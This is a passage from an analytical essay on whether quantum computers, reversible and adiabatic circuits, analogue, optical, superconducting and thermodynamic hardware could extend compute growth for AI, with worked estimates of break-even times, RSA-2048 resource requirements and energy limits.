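The most famous gain is in factoring large numbers, which would break RSA, a widely used form of encryption. Peter Shor found the algorithm in 1994. To factor N, choose a number g and look at the remainders when g, g², g³ and so on are divided by N. They repeat with some period r. For N = 15 and g = 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, so r is 4. Then g^(r/2) − 1 is 3 and g^(r/2) + 1 is 5, which are the factors of 15. (Some choices of g fail, and the user tries another.)

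For a number with 2,048 bits, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. Shor's algorithm calculates the remainders for a combination of all the exponents, then applies an operation that makes amplitudes cancel except at values related to the period. A measurement gives one of those values, and an ordinary computer can work out the period from it.

The number of gates Shor's algorithm needs to factor an n-bit number grows only as n³ (*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, 2026), so a number twice as long needs eight times as many. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 7 billion of the most resource-intensive kind of gate, including repeated runs. The best known attack with ordinary computers needs about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, operations (*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography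 in industrial applications*, 2026). If each operation took one FLOP, all the world's AI chips running at their rated speed would need nearly 5,000 years.

People usually call this speedup exponential, though the running time of the best method on ordinary computers grows slightly more slowly than that. The comparison is only with known methods, and nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly.

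The other large gain is in simulating matter. A system of n particles with two states each has 2ⁿ amplitudes. Storing all of them on an ordinary computer takes 9 petabytes for 50 particles and 10³¹ bytes for 100, but a quantum computer needs only one qubit per particle. Chemists already have good shortcuts for many materials and molecules, so a quantum computer would help most where those shortcuts fail.

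### Search and the break-even point

Most problems have much less structure than factoring. In an unstructured search, the only way to learn anything about a candidate is to check it. With N candidates and one right answer, an ordinary computer needs about N/2 checks on average. Lov Grover's 1996 quantum algorithm needs about (π/4)√N steps. For a million candidates, that is about 785 steps instead of 500,000 checks.

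With four candidates, one step is enough. All amplitudes start at ½. The algorithm first makes the right answer's amplitude negative, which lowers the average to ¼, then reflects every amplitude about that average. The three wrong answers go from ½ to 0, and the right one goes from −½ to 1. With N candidates, each step adds at most about 2/√N to the right answer's amplitude, so the algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to √N.

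Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved that a quantum algorithm that can only check candidates needs on the order of √N checks to reliably find the one right answer among N. Suppose an algorithm makes T checks. In each check, the squared magnitudes of the amplitudes on all the candidates add up to 1. Over the whole run they add up to T, so at least one candidate's total is no more than T/N. Making that candidate the right answer would change the final state by at most about 2T/√N. If T is much smaller than √N, a measurement can't reliably detect the change.

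A search through every setting of 400 on-off switches therefore still needs about 10⁶⁰ steps. For the same number of steps, Grover's algorithm can handle about twice as many switches as an ordinary search, but its steps are much slower. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that a quantum step takes 1 millisecond and an ordinary check takes 1 nanosecond. The quantum computer takes (π/4)√N milliseconds, and P ordinary processors sharing the work take N/2P nanoseconds. The two times are equal at

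T* = (π²/8) × (t_Q² / t_C) × P

where t_Q is the time for a quantum step and t_C the time for an ordinary check. For one processor, T* is about 20 minutes. For a million processors it is about 39 years, and the quantum computer wins only on searches longer than that.

A million quantum computers could also split the search, which would bring the break-even time back to 20 minutes. But each would have to be cheap enough to compete with a single processor.

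A quantum step would probably take longer than a millisecond. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one error-corrected gate of the kind needed for ordinary logic would take 170 microseconds, so only about six would fit in a millisecond. The paper considers a minimal step of 100 gates, which an ordinary processor could match in 33 nanoseconds, and simulated annealing, a real optimization method. The table gives the break-even times for both alongside the assumed example.

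| Task | Against one processor | Against a million processors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed example, quadratic speedup | 20 minutes | 39 years |
| 100 gates per step, quadratic speedup | 2.4 hours | 280 years |
| Simulated annealing, quadratic speedup | 320 days | 880,000 years |
| Simulated annealing, if the speedup were quartic | 2.9 minutes | 4.9 hours |

A quadratic speedup reduces M² steps to M, and a quartic one reduces M⁴ steps to M. Babbush and colleagues concluded that quadratic speedups would be useless on early error-corrected machines without much better error correction, but that quartic ones looked practical. They knew of only a few quartic speedups and did not expect one for simulated annealing. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) reached a similar but less pessimistic conclusion for a problem in finance.

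Designs have improved since then. Pappalardo and colleagues' plan for breaking RSA averages about 37 microseconds per gate. Because the break-even time depends on the square of the step time, this speed would shorten the break-even time in the second row about 21-fold, from 280 years to 13. Gates ten times faster still would reduce it to about seven weeks. The quadratic limit for unstructured search is permanent, but the times in the table reflect engineering limits that could change a great deal.

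### Error correction in late 2026

The gates in these estimates are slow mainly because they need error correction. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) reports that a gate between two qubits fails about 8 times in 10,000 on Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine, which holds its qubits in electrically charged atoms. Without error correction, a calculation with billions of gates would almost certainly go wrong at that rate.

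Ordinary computers can protect a bit by keeping several copies and taking a majority vote. But nobody can copy a qubit in an unknown state, and measuring it to look for errors would destroy the state. Engineers instead spread one logical qubit over many physical ones. They repeatedly measure extra check qubits to find out whether neighbouring qubits still match in certain ways, without revealing the logical qubit's state. A program called a decoder then works out which errors probably occurred.

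More physical qubits give more protection but also more chances for something to go wrong. Which effect wins depends on whether the physical error rate p is below a threshold, p_th. The logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where d, the code distance, measures the size of the code. Below the threshold, each increase of d by 2 divides the logical error rate by the same factor, p_th/p.

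*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, October 2026) reported that this factor was about 12 on Helios. A stored logical qubit suffered about 550, 38 and 5 errors per million rounds of checking at distances 3, 5 and 7. The last figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 per million. Even so, it is far below the 772 per million that Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives for Google's superconducting chip Willow.

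Storing a qubit is easier than calculating with it. Lavasani and colleagues also ran gates between pairs of logical qubits, which failed about 70 times in a million at distance 5, compared with 950 without error correction. These were Clifford gates. Quantum computing needs other gates too, because an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates. One such addition is the T gate, for which the machine must prepare special "magic" states and decode errors while it runs. Lavasani and colleagues name both as the next steps. Their experiment removes a major doubt about whether error correction works, but it did not include the gates needed for calculations beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

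Quantinuum (2026) expects its fully error-corrected machine, Apollo, to be available by 2029. The company projects that about 30,000 physical qubits would provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). This fits the measured trend, since six more increases in distance, each reducing errors by a factor of 12, would bring 5 errors per million down to about 2 per trillion. But the machine would need 300 times as many qubits as Helios, and the factor of 12 would have to hold at untested sizes.

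Error correction also weakens Noosphere89's claim that quantum computers escape the Landauer limit because they work reversibly. The gates are reversible, but the machine has to reset its check qubits repeatedly, which erases information.

### The size of a code-breaking machine

Breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key is a good test of a serious quantum computer because the calculation is long and anyone can check the result. Estimates of how large a machine this would require have fallen much faster than most people expected.

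| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Notable assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | one gate in 1,000 fails |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | the same |
| Pinnacle design, 2026 | under 100,000 | nearly a month | each qubit connects to ten others |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | a qubit flips about once in 100 years |

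The first two rows are based on the same hardware assumptions. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut the number of qubits needed at least twentyfold through better arithmetic, denser storage of idle qubits and a more efficient way to make magic states. These improvements increase effective compute without any change to the machine.

The later reductions also depend on better hardware. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the Pinnacle design as relying on connections that are harder to build and on codes that researchers have not yet simulated thoroughly. Pappalardo and colleagues at the French company Alice & Bob use "cat qubits", which store information in an oscillating electromagnetic field in a way that makes one of the two basic kinds of error very rare. The company's longest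 average time before such an error is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Reaching 100 years would require a more than millionfold improvement. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits if the time were only about an hour.

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives a still smaller minimum, but the calculation would take longer. Current devices have between hundreds and a few thousand physical qubits, so the most optimistic designs need perhaps ten times as many. The gap in quality is harder to measure. Pappalardo and colleagues put the number of logical qubits needed to break RSA at about 1,400, and Helios can hold one at code distance 7.

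Shor published his algorithm 32 years ago, and nobody has yet run it on a key of practical size. This fits the sceptic's fourth premise, about lost time. But Noosphere89 doubted that practical quantum computers would arrive before 2100, which now looks far too pessimistic.

### Contests with ordinary computers

While they wait for error correction, researchers have tried to show that present quantum computers can do something that ordinary computers cannot. In 2019 a 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to produce random samples that would have taken an ordinary computer 10,000 years, by the best estimate then available. Better methods for ordinary computers then cut that time to days, then hours, then minutes, and eventually produced better samples than the experiment in less time.

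In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) used an IBM processor to run a circuit with 64 data qubits, 12 check qubits and 314 T gates. They kept only the runs in which no check found an error, about 4 in 10,000, and collected 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes. They certified a fidelity of at least 0.349, where fidelity measures closeness to the ideal quantum state on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that the leading classical methods could not match this, but acknowledged that better ones might.

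By November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues had used eight Nvidia GPUs to produce the same number of samples in 864 seconds, six seconds faster than the experiment, with a fidelity of at least 0.908 (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, 2026). They traced the weakness to the checks, because T gates can go only where the checks won't detect them. This restriction pushed all but one of the 314 T gates past the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers, where they add little to the work of an ordinary computer.

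GPUs will not win every such contest. Qiu and colleagues expect one of their two methods to become impractical between 80 and 90 qubits. In September, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a quantum advantage with a different 61-qubit circuit in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*. A lasting quantum advantage would be an important test of quantum physics, but the task, producing random bit strings from a particular distribution, has no known use in building AI.

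### Training and running AI models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have shown a quantum computer training or running a useful AI model faster or more cheaply than ordinary chips. Experiments on real quantum hardware are still very small. *When Quantum Meets AI* (Hur, 2026) describes one in which an ordinary neural network prepared images of handwritten zeros and ones, and four qubits on an IBM machine then helped tell them apart.

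Running today's AI unchanged on a quantum computer would make it much slower, because most of the work is multiplication, which quantum computers do slowly. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes roughly a hundred error-corrected gates, which would take about 4 milliseconds at the speed in Pappalardo and colleagues' design. An H100 can do about 7 trillion operations in that time. Any quantum advantage would require an algorithm that avoids most of the multiplications.

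Several algorithms from the 2000s and 2010s seemed to offer exponential speedups for solving equations and finding patterns in data. They store a list of N numbers as the amplitudes of only log₂ N qubits, and the steps they then need can grow as slowly as log N. But the data start out in ordinary memory, and reading N numbers takes N steps, which removes the exponential gain. A special quantum memory could in principle supply all the data at once, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the ordinary processors needed to keep such a memory running could often solve the problem themselves. Reading the answer is just as hard, because each measurement of log₂ N qubits gives only log₂ N bits. The method therefore works best when the user wants a short summary, such as an average. It is less suited to producing a trained model, because the user needs all of the model's billions or trillions of numbers.

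Some of the promised speedups also shrank because researchers found better algorithms for ordinary computers. A quantum algorithm for recommending films appeared to be exponentially faster than any ordinary one, provided that it could load its data efficiently. Ewin Tang then gave an ordinary computer comparable access to the data, through a data structure that lets it pick entries at random in proportion to their squared size. As *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains, this reduced the exponential speedup to a polynomial one at most. The technique is called dequantization, and *A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (2026) extends it to another family of learning routines. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) rightly stresses that dequantization leaves polynomial speedups in place, some of them large, but the break-even table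 shows that their usefulness depends heavily on whether they are quadratic or quartic.

The best positive result so far is a proof by Zhao and colleagues that a small quantum computer can do certain kinds of classification and data compression for which any ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory. Their method reads the data one sample at a time, uses each sample to adjust the quantum state slightly, and then discards the sample, so it never has to store the whole data set in quantum memory. The proof assumes only that quantum mechanics is correct, so no improvement in classical algorithms can overturn it.

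The researchers tested the idea in simulations on ordinary computers, using film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. Fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced between ten thousand and a million times as many stored numbers. At most, that is about 60 million numbers, which fit into 240 megabytes, less memory than a cheap phone has. The saving would matter more for much larger data sets, but the method still has to read every sample. If each took a millisecond, ten trillion samples would take more than 300 years. The tasks were also simple, such as drawing a straight boundary between positive and negative reviews, and the proof does not cover training a large neural network.

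### Whether quantum computers could keep progress exponential

Some enthusiasts nevertheless expect quantum computers to take over from silicon as the next of Kurzweil's paradigms. Quantum Zeitgeist's *The Compute Singularity and Quantum Computing's Inevitable Role* argues that because each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, steady growth in the number of qubits means exponential growth in the space a computer can explore. It also argues that ordinary chips will eventually be unable to sustain the growth a singularity needs, making quantum computers necessary. The article adds that early transistors and early AI also looked unimpressive before they improved exponentially.

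The comparison with early computers is reasonable, and recent progress in error correction supports it. But the number of amplitudes is a poor measure of computing power. Qiu and colleagues sampled a 70-qubit circuit exactly on eight GPUs, although Quantum Zeitgeist claims that about 50 qubits already exceed any ordinary computer ever built. They exploited structure in the circuit to avoid storing all 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. More amplitudes help only when an algorithm can use them to produce an answer. Kurzweil's chart measured calculations per second for $1,000, and by that measure a quantum computer would do far worse than existing computers.

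*On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) rejects the idea that quantum computers would bring about superintelligence, partly on the grounds that they cannot do hypercomputation, which means solving problems that no ordinary computer could solve even with unlimited time. That limit is real, since an ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer, however slowly. But an intelligence explosion would need a great deal of ordinary computation rather than hypercomputation, so a machine that did the same work a million times faster would help enormously. The paper's better argument is that nobody has shown that general intelligence depends on quantum effects, or that solving the particular problems quantum computers are good at would lead to it.

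### Better chemistry and materials

A quantum computer might help an intelligence explosion more by improving other technologies than by running AI. Simulating electrons accurately could help people design catalysts, batteries, superconductors and materials for chips. One standard test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers have repeatedly estimated what kind of quantum computer would be needed to simulate it, as they have for breaking RSA encryption.

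Quantum Zeitgeist describes a loop in which AI finds better materials for quantum computers, which then train better AI. The first half is already happening. Google's GNoME, an AI that runs on ordinary chips, has identified 381,000 new stable crystals. Lavasani and colleagues also used neural networks as error-correction decoders, which processed each round of checks in about half a millisecond or less on an H100 GPU. Nobody has demonstrated the second half, and GNoME makes it less urgent, because to add anything, a quantum simulator would have to find materials that AI on ordinary chips would miss.

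Simulation is also only one stage in developing a material. Researchers have to make and test it, and manufacturers have to learn to produce it reliably. If a new chip material takes 20 years to reach mass production and calculation accounts for two of them, an instantaneous simulation would save two years. It might save more by preventing failed experiments, but each new generation of material would still take much longer to develop than the months it takes to train a new AI model.

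The third premise therefore looks wrong about quantum computers, at least as people now know how to use them. If an intelligence explosion ran short of compute, it would be short of ordinary arithmetic, which quantum computers are bad at, so their late arrival would do little to delay it. This could change mainly if someone discovered a quantum algorithm that trains neural networks with much more than a quadratic speedup and without first loading all the data. No theorem rules that out, since the lower bound for search applies only to problems without structure, and learning depends on finding structure. AI systems that do research could look for such an algorithm, but they could also look for better classical ones, which would run on millions of chips that already exist.

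## Reversible, analogue and other alternatives to today's chips

Several other kinds of unconventional hardware could do the ordinary arithmetic that quantum computers are bad at, perhaps with much less energy than today's chips. Reversible computing could in principle save the most energy, because a computer that never erases a bit is not subject to the Landauer limit. Analogue, optical, superconducting and probabilistic hardware mostly reduce energy use that is far above that limit, such as the energy used to move data. So far, engineers have measured much smaller savings than the companies involved have projected.

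### How a computer can avoid erasing bits

Landauer considered a computer that never deletes anything, then gave up on the idea. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), he thought it would have to record every step and would soon run out of memory. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague at IBM, found a way to clear the records without erasing them. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the memory holding the records to its original blank state.

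Copying into blank memory is reversible. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, describes it as adding x to a cell that holds 0. Subtracting x restores the 0. A computer can therefore, in principle, clear one of two copies without dissipating energy if the copies are known to be identical, but it can't clear the only copy this way.

The Toffoli gate, which Tommaso Toffoli invented in 1980, is enough to build any reversible calculation. It takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Unlike an ordinary AND gate, the Toffoli gate also outputs the first two bits unchanged, so each of their four combinations gives a different result (000, 010, 100 or 111). Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

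Suppose a computer has to check whether three bits a, b and d are all 1. It needs a scratch bit and a result bit, both starting at 0. The first gate flips the scratch bit if a and b are both 1. The second flips the result bit if the scratch bit and d are both 1. The third repeats the first.

| After | a | b | d | Scratch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
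| Gate 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Since a and b have not changed, the third gate flips the scratch bit if and only if the first one did, so the scratch bit always returns to 0 and is ready for the next calculation. An ordinary circuit would need two gates instead of three, but both would lose information.

Bennett showed that a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation in this way if the new version keeps a copy of its input. The simplest version takes about twice as many steps and needs enough memory to hold all the records. In 1989 he reduced the memory by dividing the calculation into stretches and running some of them backwards before the whole calculation finished. For a million stretches, one version of the scheme stores 55 intermediate states instead of a million, but takes 47 times as many steps as the original computation.

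A reversible computer still has to exchange data with ordinary machines. Toffoli's *Reversible Computing* (1980) concluded that the heat released in this exchange need only grow with the number of input and output lines, whereas a conventional computer's heat grows with its number of gates. The difference could be large for AI. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers takes 2 billion operations, which would erase 20 billion bits in a conventional computer at Forethought's figure of ten bits per operation. The two tables and their product contain only 24 million bits at 8 bits a number, about 800 times fewer.

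### Recovering energy by switching slowly

Reversible logic saves little energy on a conventional circuit, because switching wastes far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. When a conventional gate charges a wire of capacitance C to voltage V, it loses ½CV² as heat, however low the resistance is. It loses the same amount again when it drains the charge to ground.

Adiabatic circuits avoid most of this by raising and lowering the supply voltage gradually. The voltage across each transistor then stays small, and most of the charge flows back into the supply. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the loss from charging as

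E = (RC/T) × CV²

where R is the resistance and T is the time the voltage takes to rise, which must be much longer than RC. If T is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the conventional ½CV². If T is 200 times RC, it is a hundredth. The circuit also has to obey two rules: never turn a transistor on while there is a voltage across it, and never turn one off while current is flowing through it. Breaking either rule causes a loss that slower switching does not reduce.

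Reversible logic avoids erasing bits, which could save energy long before conventional chips approach the Landauer limit. A circuit can return the charge on a wire only through a path that matches the bit stored there. Without a record of that bit, the circuit has no such path, and the charge goes to ground. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, points out that erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit therefore incurs a full switching loss, about a million times the Landauer limit.

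The savings don't continue indefinitely as the circuit slows down. Thornton gives the energy that a real adiabatic circuit uses per cycle as roughly

E(T) ≈ (RC/T) × CV² + E_fixed + P_leak × T

E_fixed is the loss that slower switching does not reduce, and P_leak is the power that constantly leaks through the transistors. Slower switching reduces the first term but increases the last. The total is lowest when T = √(RC × CV² / P_leak), where the first and last terms are equal and add up to 2√(RC × CV² × P_leak). If engineers cut leakage a hundredfold, this sum falls only tenfold, and the circuit has to run ten times slower to reach it.

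Łukowski and colleagues simulated adiabatic gates in a commercial 16-nanometre process and found that they used as little as about a fifth of the energy of conventional ones. The largest savings came at reduced speeds and higher voltages. One fixed loss arises because the transistor that returns the charge stops conducting once the voltage falls below a threshold, so the remaining charge is not recovered. Transistors with a lower threshold leave less charge behind but leak more current, and in the simulations they saved energy only above about 100 megahertz.

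Adiabatic circuits also need more hardware. Most designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors, and the supply must deliver several precisely timed voltage ramps. They charge every node on every cycle, whereas a conventional circuit uses switching energy only when a value changes. If a signal changes in one cycle out of ten, an adiabatic circuit has to cut the loss per charge about tenfold to match a conventional circuit's switching energy. Thornton therefore expects adiabatic circuits to suit repetitive arithmetic that keeps the hardware busy, which is common in AI, rather than general-purpose processors.

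### Measured savings

*Adiabatic Reversible Computing* (2018), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Notre Dame, reports direct measurements, made with tiny thermometers on the chip, of the heat from a shift register, a simple circuit that passes bits along a line. The register gave off up to 82% less heat in reversible mode than in irreversible mode. This matched the theory well, but a shift register does no arithmetic, and the comparison was with the same circuit in irreversible mode, not with a good conventional circuit.

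The most complete test of reversible computing so far used Ice River, a chip from the London company Vaire Computing. In August 2025, the chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, calls it the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recycles energy.

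Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that a conventional driver would have lost 1.77 times as much energy as Ice River's on a bank of capacitors and 1.41 times as much on an adder, which are savings of 44% and 29%. The chip ran at 500 megahertz and was made with a 22-nanometre process, several generations old. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, and in May 2025 Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that Vaire's early tests pointed to halving the electricity for many computations. The result for the capacitors was fairly close to that figure, but the result for the adder, which does actual computing, was not.

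Vaire deliberately kept the logic simple. Co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company put more effort into the resonator, the circuit that recycles the energy, and that a second chip would aim for competitive speed, power and size. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire planned a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. It also cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as irreversible ones. Going from 1.41 to 4,000 would take more than eleven doublings. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* reports that the company's silicon was still meant as proof of concept as of April 2026.

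Devices made from other materials might outperform silicon transistors. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) presents an analysis in which a reversible circuit recycles about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, after accounting for losses in the resistors that keep it stable. A working processor with the same recycling rate would lose about a thirtieth as much energy per cycle as one that recycled none.

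### Why slower chips cost more

In the range where adiabatic switching works well, a chip running at half speed loses half as much energy per operation. Two such chips can therefore do the work of one full-speed chip on half the power, and ten chips at a tenth of the speed can do it on a tenth. AI can benefit from this because its arithmetic divides easily among processors.

At present prices, running chips more slowly to save energy would cost far more than it saved. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If it worked adiabatically, replacing it with two half-speed chips would cost an extra $30,000 and save $1,500. Even if chips cost a tenth as much, the second one would cost $3,000 to save the same $1,500. Slowing down makes financial sense only if a chip costs less than the electricity it will use. Reversible computing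 could still be worth having where electricity is scarce or heat is hard to remove, but a laboratory short of chips would want to run them faster.

One proposal for a reversible computer that would avoid this trade and run fast without losses used frictionless billiard balls that calculate by colliding. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, quotes Bennett's calculation that the changing gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the errors would mean erasing information, which the design was meant to avoid. Earley concludes that a practical reversible computer must give off some heat, and that the heat per operation rises with speed.

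The advantage of reversible computing grows with the size of the computer. Heat has to leave through the surface, so a computer of volume V and surface area A can shed heat only in proportion to A. In an irreversible computer, each operation releases at least a fixed amount of heat, so the total number of operations per second can also grow only in proportion to A. In a reversible computer whose parts all run at rate f, the heat per operation is proportional to f, and the total heat per second is proportional to Vf². To stay within the surface limit, f must fall as √(A/V), so the total number of operations per second, Vf, grows as √(AV).

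Making a spherical computer 100 times wider would therefore let it do 10,000 times as many operations a second if it is irreversible and 100,000 times as many if it is reversible. But each part of the larger reversible computer would run ten times more slowly. The larger machine would suit work that divides into independent pieces, but it would lengthen the generation time of a self-improvement loop whose steps have to follow one another.

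### Analogue and brain-inspired chips

Conventional chips spend most of their energy moving numbers, and analogue chips avoid much of that by doing the multiplication inside the memory. They store each weight of a neural network as the conductance of a tiny component. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. With 0.2 volts across 3 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across 5 microsiemens, the wire carries 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamperes, so the circuit has done two multiplications and an addition without fetching a weight.

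The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert the current back into a number. The VLSI Symposium's *Technical Tip Sheet* (2022) says that the converters limit performance and that noise reduces accuracy. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a memory block without conventional converters and improved energy efficiency 11.6-fold. That figure applies to one block, and a whole chip also needs digital circuits for everything that isn't multiplication.

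Precision is a harder problem. Each extra bit requires halving the effect of random thermal noise, which takes about four times as much energy. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore multiplies the energy of an analogue operation by about 256, while a simple digital multiplier becomes only about four times as large. Analogue hardware therefore makes most sense for very short numbers, which digital chips now use too.

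Some brain-inspired chips keep the memory close to the arithmetic but stay digital. In IBM's 2023 tests, its NorthPole chip classified 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable process. NorthPole keeps the whole network in its own memory, so a large language model has to be spread over many chips. Other brain-inspired chips imitate neurons more closely by sending brief pulses. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts, which is about 10,000 times as much power per neuron as the brain uses. Intel says the machine can run all its neurons 20 times as fast as the brain's, and up to 200 times as fast when fewer are in use. However, the artificial neurons are much simpler than the brain's.

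### The brain as a benchmark

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 30 years that adds up to about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in six months. Human-level intelligence therefore doesn't physically require a power station, although engineers may not be able to copy what the brain does.

Training Grok 4 on H100s would take about 50 million kilowatt-hours even if the chips ran at their full rated speed, more than 9,000 times as much energy as those 30 years of thinking. The chips use about 20 times as much energy per operation as the brain, and the training run used 500 times as many operations as Forethought estimates for a human lifetime of learning. The comparison is unfair in several ways, since some of the brain's learning happened in advance through evolution, and Grok 4 was trained on far more text than any person reads. Still, most of the gap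 comes from the number of operations that learning takes, which better hardware would not change.

Jacob Cannell's disputed 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* argues that the brain is about as energy-efficient as a conventional learning machine of its kind can be. If so, switching from biological to artificial hardware would not by itself bring a huge gain in efficiency.

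A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If the brain's synapses handle 10¹⁴ signals a second in total, each signal uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 70 million times the Landauer limit. Cannell treated a synapse as an analogue multiplier, which needs far more energy than that limit because a signal carried by N particles fluctuates by about √N. Distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) therefore takes about 256² particles, or 65,000. If moving each one reliably takes an electronvolt, the signal needs 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about a twentieth of what the brain uses. Wiring accounts for much of the rest.

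But Cannell's critics pointed out that these figures apply only to particular methods. A digital circuit can multiply 8-bit numbers with hundreds of gates instead of 65,000 particles, and sending a signal a given distance doesn't take a fixed amount of energy. Light loses only about 5% of its energy in a kilometre of optical fibre.

Estimates for silicon also suggest that the brain's energy efficiency is not an upper limit. By Forethought's figures, the brain gets about five times as many FLOP per joule as the chips of 2025. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of silicon's limit, counted in four-bit operations per joule, is more than 90 times the brain's figure. This is far from proof, because a four-bit operation may be worth less than whatever a synapse does, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude. But if silicon can't beat the brain, at least one of these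 figures would have to be badly wrong.

### Light, superconductors and noise

Jon Peddie Research distinguishes two kinds of optical hardware. Photonic interconnects use light to carry data between ordinary chips. Photonic processors use light to do the arithmetic, and the firm counts seven companies building them. Interconnects address one of the main problems in running AI, moving data between chips, because light can carry more data over longer distances than copper and loses less energy.

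The case for optical arithmetic is weaker so far. Beams of light can multiply and add as they pass through a chip, but the machine still stores its numbers electronically and has to convert them to light and back. In 2025 Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that ran standard neural networks at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100. Optical components are also micrometres across or larger, which limits how many fit on a chip.

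Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and switch with very little energy, but they must be kept extremely cold. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips at −269°C using an estimated five times the Landauer limit. The claimed energy advantage over today's chips is a million-fold before cooling is counted. A perfect refrigerator would reduce that to about 14,000-fold. Real ones at this temperature use hundreds of watts or more to remove one watt of heat, and at 500 watts the advantage would be about 2,000-fold. That would still be impressive, but the estimate is for a memory bit rather than a whole computer.

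Superconducting logic has got somewhat further. In 2021, researchers at Yokohama National University described a small processor with more than 20,000 superconducting switches. They estimated that it used about 80 times less energy than a comparable semiconductor chip, even including cooling. The processor used a superconducting form of adiabatic switching, and Thornton notes that engineers already have well-developed open design tools for it. But the switches are much larger than transistors, and dense superconducting memory has been difficult to make. A modern AI chip has 208 billion transistors, about ten million times the number of switches in the processor.

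Probabilistic or "thermodynamic" hardware uses noise that other chips have to suppress. Some AI methods need random samples from a complicated distribution, which conventional chips need a lot of arithmetic to produce. A circuit that thermal noise switches randomly between states could produce them directly, if its designers make each state as likely as the distribution requires. The company Extropic and researchers at MIT project that certain AI computations could become up to 10,000 times more energy-efficient, according to IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026). The figure comes from simulations, and a commercial chip seems years away. Today's language models would gain little, because they use nearly all their energy on multiplication and hardly any on random sampling. Developers would first have to build sampling-based models that work as well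 as today's.

### What the alternatives mean for the third premise

The third premise, that only a new computing paradigm could raise the limits on today's chips, is correct for the Landauer limit but much too strong for the engineering limits that chips will reach first. Optical links and memory placed next to the arithmetic units can raise those engineering limits without changing the transistors, so there may be no single point at which progress stops until a new paradigm arrives.

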